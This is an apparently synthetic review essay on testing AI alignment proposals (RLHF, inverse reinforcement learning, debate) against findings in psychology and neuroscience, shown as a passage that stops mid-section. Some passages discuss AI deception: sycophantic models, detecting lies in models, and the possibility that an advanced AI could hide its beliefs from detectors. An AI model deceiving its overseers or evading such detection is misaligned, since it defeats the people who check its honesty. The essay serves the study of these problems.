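# Testing AI Alignment Proposals Against Cognitive Science and Neuroscience

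## The assumptions alignment proposals make about people

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. It is difficult partly because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that cooks for a family. The robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner, because it has no information about what the animal means to its owners. The cause is an omission by the designers, not malice, and such omissions can do more harm in more capable machines.

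They left out a fact about people. Anyone who proposes a way to align AI has to assume many such facts, about how people choose and judge, how they acquire their values, and why they care about one another. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied these matters for decades, so at least some of the assumptions can be tested.

Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use roughly the definition above, and take human values to be whatever causes a person to choose one option over another, suitably corrected by reflection. Steven Byrnes, in the *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could figure things out and get things done across the whole range that people can, as aligned if it has the motivations its designers meant it to have.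 A machine that wanted only to design a better solar cell would be aligned if its designers intended that. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. A discovery about human values bears directly on whether a system is aligned under Irving and Askell's definition, but under Byrnes's it bears on whether the designers chose their aim well and knew how to reach it.

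### The main terms

A *reward function* is the rule that scores what a learning system does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that relies on these scores, the system tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that score well. Without scores, it has nothing to learn from. Byrnes remarks that MuZero, a game-playing program, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

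In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters grade a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the alignment such methods produce as fragile and shallow, because the resulting systems often tell users what they want to hear, and further training on examples of insecure computer code can make a system misbehave in settings unrelated to programming.

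In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes an agent's choices and infers what the agent values, on the principle that the right reward function is one that would explain those choices.

*Scalable oversight* methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method's inventors hope that telling the truth is the winning strategy.

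*Brain-like AGI* is a possible future general AI that learns by principles similar to the human brain's, though its motives need not be human-like. Byrnes stresses that programmers could give it any reward function they liked, and that the wrong one would leave it callously indifferent to human welfare. He also regards today's large language models as a profoundly different class of algorithm, so his conclusions about one do not apply to the other.

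An *alignment proposal* is a specified method, or family of methods, for making an AI system act as people intend. Some authors call it an "alignment paradigm". RLHF and debate are both proposals. A research agenda is a programme of work that may or may not lead to a proposal. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, set out an agenda with two parallel parts: simulating simple nervous systems in realistic detail, including the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and studying how human values arise in the brain. They do not claim that an engineer could use this agenda to align a system, and an engineer could not. A view of how research should proceed is more general still, for instance that the field ought to recruit social scientists, and people who share such a view may pursue quite different agendas. The three are not rivals,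 because an experiment can contradict what a proposal assumes about people, whereas an agenda is mostly judged by whether it leads to useful results.

### Three roles for the human mind

Alignment proposals treat human minds as the source of the training signal, as the holders of the values the machine is meant to infer, or as a precedent or model for the machine's own motivation.

In RLHF, people are the source of the values the system learns. Irving and Askell describe the basic scheme as asking people many questions about what is better or worse, training a model on the answers, and optimising the AI system against that model. If people always answered accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the machine learning. The scheme assumes that an answer reflects the rater's values and not how the question was asked. An experimenter can test this by holding two options fixed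 and varying something that should make no difference. Voudouris and colleagues point to decades of such results. An irrelevant third option shifts people's preference between the other two, an arbitrary starting number skews their estimates (anchoring), and people often stop searching once they find something good enough (satisficing). They also note that researchers have rarely applied this work to open-ended text, which is much of what RLHF raters judge, so the size of the distortion there is uncertain.

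Raters can give wrong answers from lack of knowledge as well as from bias. Whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, may depend on details of medicine and law that the rater has never learned, and rewording the question will not provide them. In such cases, RLHF runs into the problem of scalable oversight.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes people the object of study. Sarma and Hay report three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that give the idea its usual form: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. One common way to formalise the learning is Bayes' rule. Write *R* for a candidate reward function and *B* for the behaviour the machine observes. Then

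P(*R* | *B*) ∝ P(*B* | *R*) × P(*R*).

The left side is the probability the machine assigns to *R* being what the person values, after observing their behavior. P(*B* | *R*) is the *human model*, the assumed link between what a person values and what they choose or say. P(*R*) is the prior, the probability the machine assigns to *R* before observing anyone. Both terms on the right are claims about human psychology, and the machine needs both to learn anything from a choice.

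The machine must then act on what it has learned. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, quotes Daniel Dewey's rule that the machine should take the action with the highest expected value, averaged over all the utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) that remain possible, each weighted by its probability. Sotala thinks the rule is a reasonable start but very general, because it provides no criterion for judging whether a utility function is correct.

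The simplest model of people assumes that they choose roughly what they value. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that this assumption fails. People's choices are well known to violate the axioms of utility theory, the consistency conditions a chooser must meet to have a utility function, but Sotala considers this far from the most serious difficulty. He is more troubled that the theory treats a preference as a black box, with no room for conflict inside the chooser. In a task called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the tray he or she did *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. A machine that assumed these children were choosing what they value would conclude that they want fewer treats.

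The example is a good objection to the simplest model of humans, but not to inverse reinforcement learning in general, because a model that allowed for weak self-control could interpret the same pointing correctly. Sotala's appeal to neuroscience is harder to accommodate. Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", which is close to appetite or craving, from "liking", which is close to enjoyment, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. If choices follow wanting, a machine that learns from choices may learn people's cravings and serve those. Someone then has to decide whether wanting or liking counts as the value, because observing more behaviour won't settle the question.

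Sotala's own answer uses a distinction from reinforcement learning between reward, which the learner receives now, and a *value function*, which assigns to each situation the reward the learner can expect to follow from it. He suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has previously received reward, and that the good or bad feeling attached to a concept at least partly encodes its value. In support, he cites rats that normally dislike intensely salty tastes but come to want and like them when short of salt, as one would expect of a value function that takes the animal's state into account. He also cites an Atari-playing program from DeepMind that came to represent game situations of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked different on the screen. The program shows that a learner can organise its concepts this way, but it is not evidence that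 people do. Sotala calls his decision to concentrate on liking a preliminary conjecture.

Sotala mainly criticizes the human model, while Sarma and Hay focus on the prior, the machine's initial guess about human values. They informally divide those values into the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they rely on affective neuroscience, which studies emotion in the brains of people and other animals, and on Jaak Panksepp's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They argue that a machine that began with a better guess could learn from fewer examples and so would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. This benefit depends on the guess being right, and Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) concede in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* that there are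 major controversies in the fields that would have to supply that guess.

The human mind's remaining role is as a precedent. People are general intelligences, and many of them care about others, so perhaps a machine could come to care in the same way. Byrnes proposes "social-instinct AGI", a brain-like AGI with a reward function modelled on the innate drives behind human friendship and compassion. His proposal makes the testable assumption that such drives exist as specific circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, and that prosocial desires ultimately come from them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls humans an attractive model for AI safety.

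Proposals of this kind also depend on the *transfer assumption*, the premise that what is true of human minds is also true of the AI system in question. Sarma and Hay reject one reason for believing it, anthropomorphic bias, which is the default expectation that any AI will behave like a person. They reject it because, as far as anyone knows, a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal. They see a better reason in anthropomorphic design, which means deliberately building a particular system to share important features with the human mind. Engineers then have to achieve the likeness, and others can check whether they did.

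A single paper can give emotions both roles. Sarma and Hay introduce mammalian emotions as a starting guess about what people value, but they also describe an AI system "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which would make the same emotions part of the machine's own motivation. The difference matters for emotions such as rage, which is on Panksepp's list. Accounting for rage in people will help a machine predict their behavior, but hardly anyone would want rage to motivate the machine itself.

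### From early surveys to the 2026 workshop

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, surveyed moral psychology, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. In the literature that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed, research on value alignment began in earnest around 2015. In 2016, Sotala, in a paper on defining values, and Sarma and Hay, in one on mammalian values, asked what neuroscience and psychology could reveal about the values a machine is supposed to learn. Irving and Askell called in 2019 for experiments on the people whose answers a machine would learn from, and announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists to run them. Byrnes first published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in early 2022; about half of its fifteen posts cover neuroscience, and the rest apply it to safety. In 2024,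 the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues gathered proposals that had often existed only in white papers, blog posts and short talks.

For all this activity, Voudouris and colleagues judge that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop and deploy the most advanced systems. Their paper proposes a half-day workshop for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, with the aim of drawing more of its members into the subject. None of the four questions they pose is directly about the human mind as a precedent for machine motivation, although one of the planned talks, by Max Kleiman-Weiner, has the title "Machines that care like us". The questions are these:

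1. What is the target of alignment? People's values are not directly observable, depend on context, differ between individuals and cultures, and change over time, so a method that presupposes one stable and coherent set of them is aiming at something that does not exist.
2. How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones? This is the problem of scalable oversight: how to amplify a weak or sparse human signal until it can guide a system whose work the human cannot evaluate.
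3. How does interaction with AI change people's values, and what should alignment researchers do about it? Current methods optimise the machine against a fixed human target, but in ordinary social life people hold one another to account, and new technologies have altered values many times before.
4. What do human feedback signals actually measure? If the known distortions of human judgement contaminate the ratings that train AI systems, someone has to work out how to interpret those ratings and correct for the bias.

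## How a finding about minds can count for or against a proposal

Suppose psychologists discover that people trust an argument more when the speaker sounds confident. Whether this counts against an alignment proposal depends on the role human reasoning plays in it. If the proposal relies on human judges to decide debates between AI systems, the finding counts against it directly. If the designer only hopes that the AI will reason much as people do, the finding matters only if the AI has the same weakness, which needs a separate argument.

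Researchers have suggested four ways to use such findings to evaluate a proposal. They can test its assumptions about people, use people as an existence proof or a counterexample, compare what several theories of cognition predict about it, or define a concept such as deception and validate the definition in human brains before looking for that concept in AI models.

### Testing the assumption directly

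The simplest procedure is to find what a proposal assumes about people, work out how they would behave if the assumption were false, and run an experiment to see whether they behave that way. Debate, for example, works only if human judges tend to side with the honest debater. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests replacing the two AI debaters with people and keeping the human judge, so the experiment needs no machine learning. An experimenter who knows the right answers could ask one debater to defend a wrong answer and count how often the judge accepts it.

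The judge is a person in both the experiment and the real scheme, so a result about judges applies without any assumption about how AI systems think. The debaters, however, are people in the experiment and AI systems in the real scheme. If AI systems are better than people at making falsehoods sound plausible, the experiment will overstate how reliable judges are. It could also understate their reliability, if the extra skill helps honest debaters more. Irving and Askell expect lessons from the human version to carry over to machines, but that expectation needs separate support for the debaters.

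### People as existence proofs and counterexamples

Alex Turner is an alignment researcher who helped develop shard theory, the hypothesis that human values are many context-dependent influences on decisions, built up by reward during life. He argues that people are an untapped source of evidence about alignment. He proposes testing general claims about what intelligent systems must or cannot be like by checking whether they are true of people.

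A finding about people can disprove a claim about all learning systems, even if AI systems don't resemble people, because one counterexample is enough. For example, someone might claim that any system that learns from reward will end up caring only about reward. People learn at least partly from reward, yet most parents would refuse a drug that made them blissfully indifferent to their children. If that description of people is right, the claim is false.

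Much less follows about any particular machine. The claim could be false of people and still true of every AI system anyone builds. To conclude from "learning from reward can produce care for others" that "this training method will produce it", an engineer would have to know which features of people make them develop that care, and build those features into the machine.

People are also counterexamples to some hopeful claims. For example, some people are cruel, so a human brain and a human upbringing do not guarantee kindness. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, warns against assuming that everything about humans is safe, and recommends copying only the behaviours and computations that would make AI safer. It acknowledges that scientists poorly understand many of these, including how people simulate one another's minds to cooperate.

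The essay *Neuroscience and Alignment* relies more heavily on people. It describes the human brain as a working example of a value-aligned system and concludes that researchers should decode human values, or whatever generates them, directly from the brain. One commenter objected that the brain's moral reasoning is aligned with human values in the way that a puddle is aligned with the shape of its hole. The commenter argued that moral reasoning exists in balance with many other forces, such as a person's social environment and the brain's limited size, so the fit might disappear if the same decision-making algorithms ran in a brain 357 times larger. The author replied that most people would keep the drive not to kill their friends and family, and that finding out what determines a person's values is a technical problem, though perhaps a hard one.

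The objection is a good one, because a brain's alignment with the values of its own person is hardly surprising. The useful precedent is that one person can care about another, which people do under particular conditions, including that nobody is vastly more capable than everybody else. An engineer relying on this precedent has to ask what would happen without that condition, and ordinary human beings provide little evidence about that.

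### The transfer assumption

An argument from people to machines depends on the transfer assumption. *Neuroscience and Alignment* defends it by claiming that biological and artificial neural networks rest on the same fundamental principles. When another commenter asked whether anyone understands either kind of network well enough to say this, the author made the weaker claim that it would not be surprising if the brain used whatever makes artificial networks work. Even if that is true, two systems that learn in the same way can acquire different goals if they receive different rewards.

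The assumption can be true for one finding and false for another, depending on whether people and the AI system share the mechanism that produced the finding. Showing that they do requires evidence about the AI system.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a finding can change the odds on a claim. Let *A* be a claim about an AI system, for instance that a certain kind of training will make it reluctant to deceive. Let *F* be a finding about people who had a comparable upbringing. Suppose that people and the AI system share the relevant mechanism, and that *F* then has a probability of 0.8 if *A* is true and 0.2 if *A* is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so someone who observes *F* should multiply the odds on *A* by 4. A person who began at 50% should move to 80%.

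Now suppose there is only a 0.3 chance that they share the mechanism, and that otherwise *F* is a coin toss that has nothing to do with *A*. Then

P(*F* | *A*) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

P(*F* | not *A*) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41

and the ratio falls to about 1.4. Suppose also that the study itself has only a 0.5 chance of being sound, and that an unsound study is another coin toss. The probabilities become 0.545 and 0.455, and the ratio is about 1.2.

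| What is uncertain | P(*F*) if *A* is true | P(*F*) if *A* is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in *A*, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither transfer nor the finding | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Transfer (0.3) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.4 | 59% |
| Transfer (0.3) and soundness (0.5) | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.2 | 54.5% |

So a finding that looked like strong evidence shifts a neutral observer's estimate by less than five percentage points. In this calculation, the chance of a shared mechanism and the chance that the study is sound matter only through their product, here 0.15. Repeating the study until nobody doubts it would only bring the ratio back up to 1.4, and researchers would have to study the AI system to get stronger evidence than that.

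The calculation makes three independence assumptions:

- Whether people and the AI system share the mechanism is independent of whether *A* is true. This fails if *A* is itself a claim about likeness, such as "the system will feel sympathy as people do".
- Whether the study is sound is independent both of *A* and of whether the mechanism is shared.
- When the mechanism is not shared or the study is unsound, *F* is equally likely whether *A* is true or false. The calculation also sets that probability at 0.5, which is generous if researchers tend to publish the result they hoped for. If unsound studies reported *F* nine times in ten regardless of the truth, the last ratio in the table would be about 1.1.

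Direct tests of people avoid the largest of these losses. If *A* is the claim that human judges can spot the honest debater, then the experiment and the proposal both involve human minds, so the 0.3 becomes 1. The same study, with the same 0.5 chance of being sound, now has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The volunteers may still differ from the judges a company would hire, which is a familiar problem in psychology.

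### Comparing several theories

Any model of human values simple enough to compute with omits a great deal about people, and different models omit different things. One way to cope is to apply several competing theories of cognition to the same proposal and compare their predictions. Advocates of this approach regard theories as tools and would concentrate on perhaps five to seven that already have solid mathematics and experiments behind them. They would also consider how many people outside AI safety work on a theory, and even whether leading AI scientists are likely to find arguments based on it persuasive, although this last criterion has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

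Suppose a machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning watches a smoker buy another packet of cigarettes, though he says he wants to give up. On the simplest utility theory, he values smoking more than giving up. On Kent Berridge's account of wanting and liking, he may crave a cigarette that he will barely enjoy. Theories of bounded rationality, on which people decide as well as their limited time and attention allow, suggest that he may have bought the packet out of habit. All three would lead to the same conclusion about a hungry man who buys bread, so the designer can be fairly confident of what the machine infers in that case. The designer needs an experiment to interpret the smoker's purchase. If the smoker bought the packet out of habit, asking him to pause and think at the till should often change what he buys, whereas a craving should be harder to shift.

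The approach also arranges theories in a graph, in which each arrow connects a general theory with a more specific one. The general theory abstracts from the specific one, which grounds it by supplying evidence. The graph has no loops, so no theory can support itself. For example, active inference might be near the top. It is the theory that brains and other agents act to reduce their surprise at what they sense. Branches could lead down from it to the physiology of the brain and to theories of how artificial networks learn. Experiments on brains would support active inference, which would then lend some support to the theories of artificial networks.

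This argument also relies on the transfer assumption, but through a general theory. Evidence about brains can bear on machines in this way only if the theory covers both and predicts something definite about each. Active inference often fails the second condition. An agent might be able to reduce its surprise a lot over one year or a little over ten, and the theory does not determine which it should choose. A theory compatible with either choice cannot count against a proposal that depends on one of them. Also, two theories derived from the same general theory may agree because they inherited the same assumption, in which case their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one theory alone.

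### Validating a definition in the brain

To find out whether an AI system is lying, one needs to know what lying is. The usual definition refers to belief, because a liar asserts something that he or she does not believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain*, a proposal for an experiment, recommends starting with people, since one can usually discover what a trustworthy person believes by asking. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

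1. Define belief and lying in terms of how a system processes information, so that the definition could apply both to neurons and to computer chips.
2. Record people's brain activity while they judge statements true or false, and check whether a candidate method can recover their judgements from the recordings.
3. Get people to lie, and check whether the method still recovers what they believe.
4. Rely on the method in AI models only if it has passed these tests.

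The candidate is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced for language models in 2022. The method searches a model's internal activity on many pairs of statements, each a claim and its negation, for a pattern that marks one as true and the other as false. The patterns it found predicted whether statements were true more accurately than the models' own answers did, and they remained accurate when the answers were wrong. It is unclear whether such a pattern is a *belief*, because a model may contain information it never uses.

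Under the proposal, researchers would look for a similar pattern in scans from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity. If people could hide their beliefs from the method, say by thinking about something else, there would be more reason to fear that an advanced AI system could do so too. The proposal reports no results, and its author worries mainly that the method can detect beliefs only through language, while people and animals form many beliefs without language.

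An experiment on human deception shows how hard the third step is. Lee, Niu and colleagues (*Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, 2024) scanned 33 people while they played two games for money. In each game, the player saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for the player and one better for the partner. The player then sent the partner a message about which to choose. In the deception game, the message made a claim that could be true or false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, it made a request, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". The payoffs were identical, so a player could be equally selfish in both games but could lie only in the deception game.

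The researchers trained a program on brain scans from the deception game. Given one averaged scan of a new person lying and another of the same person telling the truth, it identified which was which 78.8% of the time. When they applied it to the control game, where nobody could lie, it separated selfish from generous choices 69.7% of the time, and the two figures did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The program could not distinguish lies from selfish requests at all, so much of what it had learned to detect was something other than deception.

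Lee and colleagues then corrected the program. Let *b* be the list of weights that it gives to each point in the brain, and let *C* describe how activity at each point varies with selfishness in the control game. They replaced *b* with

*b* − [(*C* · *b*) / (*C* · *C*)] *C*,

which removes the part of *b* that lines up with *C* and leaves the rest alone. The corrected program could no longer predict choices in the control game. It could distinguish lies from merely selfish requests, but only just: given one of each, it ranked them correctly 53.3% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. That is some evidence of a signal specific to deception in the brain, but it is far too weak to serve as a lie detector. It is also specific only in comparison with this control game, and other things that accompany lying could still be part of it.

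Researchers can make the same mistake when they find a pattern in an AI model that appears whenever the model deceives. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* explains that a mental process can be inferred from a pattern of brain activity only if the pattern occurs with that process and no other. In the brain, one pattern can occur with many processes, and one process with many patterns. Researchers who study models need the equivalent of the control game, a task in which the model has the same incentives but cannot lie. They should also make sure that the model itself chooses whether to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that people who lie on an experimenter's instructions never have to decide whether to be honest. Lee and colleagues let their players choose, though only a few dollars depended on the choice.

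A definition of deception drawn from people is most useful where a model's outputs are hardest to check. If the aim is simply to stop models from misleading people, a definition in terms of behaviour will often do. It would cover, for example, a language model that gives false answers because the conversation has led it to play a character who gets things wrong. Such a model may have no belief that it is contradicting, so a detector validated on human liars could miss it, but it still misleads the user. However, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain* argues that people will find it increasingly difficult to check what AI systems tell them, and that a speaker can also mislead by choosing which truths to mention. In those cases, looking inside the model may be the only option.

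### What people value and what an AI should value

A philosopher might object to all four procedures by arguing that facts about what people value do not settle what an AI system *should* value. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) states the principle behind this objection: premises can fully support a conclusion about what someone ought to do only if at least one of them is about what is right or good. For example, "Few people tell the truth" does not imply that lying is ethical.

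Kim and colleagues use the principle to criticise what they call mimetic alignment, in which a machine imitates human behaviour, preferences or opinions. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would follow a principle of honesty whatever the average person does. The researchers accept that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument for imitation valid. They reject the premise because most people cheat a little and people do not want to have all the values they observe in others. This is a strong objection to copying raw behaviour. It is weaker against Irving and Askell, who want to learn the values people would have after reflection, although someone still has to decide what counts as good reflection.

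Kim and colleagues think that facts about people are relevant. Under one of their anchored principles, an agent should act only on reasons that would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. A thief who steals a watch from an open display because he can get away with it violates the principle, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same. The principle comes from ethical theory, but a machine that was wrong about how people behave, such as how shops would respond to theft, would misapply it.

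Science can also cast doubt on the values themselves. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare our values to a belief produced by a pill. If you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you should stop trusting the belief, even though it might be true. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection likewise shaped our values without regard to what is right. Some target particular values, such as favouring our own species, and others target morality as a whole. The arguments include a premise about when a belief is justified, so they do not derive an "ought" from an "is". Dale and Saad stress that the arguments are extremely controversial, but think that even unsound ones can matter, for example by changing how confident the designers should be in their values.

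The best reply to the philosopher distinguishes, as Dale and Saad also do, the normative problem of which values an AI system should have from the technical problem of getting it to act on them. Most of the tests described here concern the technical problem, since they check whether a proposal can do what its designers intend. If judges in a debate cannot tell which side is honest, debate will not reliably reveal the truth, and this is a defect whether the designers are utilitarians or Kantians.

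Debunking arguments also raise a feasibility problem. A system that behaved well throughout training might encounter such an argument after its release, find it convincing and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, since a capable system with internet access would probably find them or work them out itself.

The reply does not cover every use of brain science, however. *Neuroscience and Alignment* proposes to find human values in the brain and give them to machines, so facts about people supply its target as well as its method. One commenter on the essay noted that values might be visible in the brain to anyone who looks closely enough, or might be identifiable only after deciding which parts of human psychology belong to morality. In the second case, someone with views about ethics would still have to make that decision, even with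 a complete map of the brain.

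## Experiments on choice and moral judgement

An AI system that learns values by watching people choose depends on its human model. The most common one in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is *Boltzmann rationality*, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. On this model, the probability that a person chooses option *c* is

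P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × U(*c*)),

where U(*c*) is the value the person expects from the option and β is how reliably the person picks the better one. If β is 0, the choice is random. As β grows, the person comes closer to always taking the best option. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they are random and that costly ones are rarer than cheap ones.

Suppose that a man can have cake or fruit every evening and takes cake on 80% of nights. Set β to 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

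U(cake) − U(fruit) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A machine using this model infers that cake is worth 1.39 units more to him, and fills his fridge with cake.

Now suppose he has a present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate enjoyment, that adds 2 units to cake when he chooses. The same 80% then implies that U(cake) + 2 − U(fruit) = 1.39, so fruit is worth 0.61 units more to him than cake. Watching him for another thousand evenings would not show whether he has this bias, because it would only confirm the 80%.

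Asking him in the morning to choose that evening's dessert might help. If the bias has no effect that far ahead, he should pick cake only about 35% of the time, whereas the model without the bias again predicts 80%. Psychologists and economists often describe such reversals with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides a reward's value by, for example, 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay in days. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day arrives, the same person switches to preferring the $100.

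Framing and context effects cause a different problem. An operation with a 90% survival rate is the same operation as one with a 10% death rate, so the model predicts that a patient is equally likely to accept it under either description. It also implies that

P(cake)/P(fruit) = exp(β × [U(cake) − U(fruit)]),

and nothing on the right-hand side refers to any other dessert. Adding ice cream to the menu therefore can't change the odds between cake and fruit, yet Voudouris and colleagues count shifts of exactly this kind among the known distortions of human judgement. If these findings hold up, adjusting β will not save the model, because β controls only how much noise there is. A machine using it would mistake a change in the menu for a change in what the person values.

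### Inferring preferences and biases together

One solution is to have the machine infer the biases as well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about the world, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it foresees its own lapses. Their program takes many combinations of these and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is, given what the agent did.

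They tested it on a small map with several places to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to another doughnut shop closer to where she started. The program infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is "naive", meaning she did not foresee how tempting the shop would be from nearby. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by much, or she would have walked past. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program can explain this if she foresaw the temptation, or if she was heading for a noodle shop and did not know it was closed.

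The difference from the standard model is clearest over several trips. When an agent ate doughnuts twice and once took Beth's route to the café, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen trips suggesting that the agent liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent yielded to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation, and the program's three most plausible explanations for each route matched theirs. In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% judged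 that the agent preferred the café.

That last figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what that person values most, because if they did, nearly everyone should have answered "doughnuts". A more basic limitation is that the experiments measure agreement between a program and human observers. Alice and Beth are cartoons with no preferences of their own, so nobody could check whether the observers were right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human opinion as a priority.

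### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Evans and colleagues gave their program a list of biases to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a machine without such a list can't work out a person's values and biases from behaviour alone, even if it is designed to favour simple explanations over complicated ones.

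They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the machine already knows the person's *policy* π, a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. The machine has to explain π with a reward function *R*, which represents the person's values, and a *planner* *p*, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An explanation is compatible with the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π. But any reward function is compatible with π given a suitable planner, such as one that produces π whatever the reward function is.

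Scientists often face many explanations that fit their data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing (*R* is always 0), and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
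- The person is perfectly rational, and *R* gives 1 point for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The person is perfectly *anti*-rational and always takes the action with the lowest reward, while *R* gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible explanation. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd explanations. None of them can therefore be much longer than the simplest compatible explanation. Similarly, if you reverse the sign of the reward function in the true explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a man who loves cake from one who hates it and reliably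 picks what he hates.

The proof requires a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger but unproven claim, that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify such differences. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this claim.

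They conclude that the machine needs a *normative assumption* about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, which it can't derive from observation alone. People evidently make such assumptions, since they judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree. The result therefore shows that someone has to supply the assumptions, not that inverse reinforcement learning is hopeless.

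Psychology can provide some of them. Nobody who studies people thinks they consistently choose what they hate. But an experiment can show only that our man chooses fruit in the morning and cake in the evening. We have to decide that the morning choice is the better guide to his values before we can call the evening choice a bias, and someone who prizes spontaneity might disagree. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate standard utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

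In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks instead of assuming them. According to later work in the field, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, and their method did little better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. They attributed the small benefit to their neural network being a brittle planner, which better engineering might fix. The need for prior knowledge is harder to avoid, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives reason to expect it.

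### How much an imperfect human model matters

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give one answer for the worst case and another for more ordinary cases in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

In the worst case, they prove, a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead the machine to infer very wrong values. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions by as little as you like, but whose values the machine would infer with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, they change the probabilities of only the exact actions the machine observed, and real people's biases are unlikely to follow that pattern.

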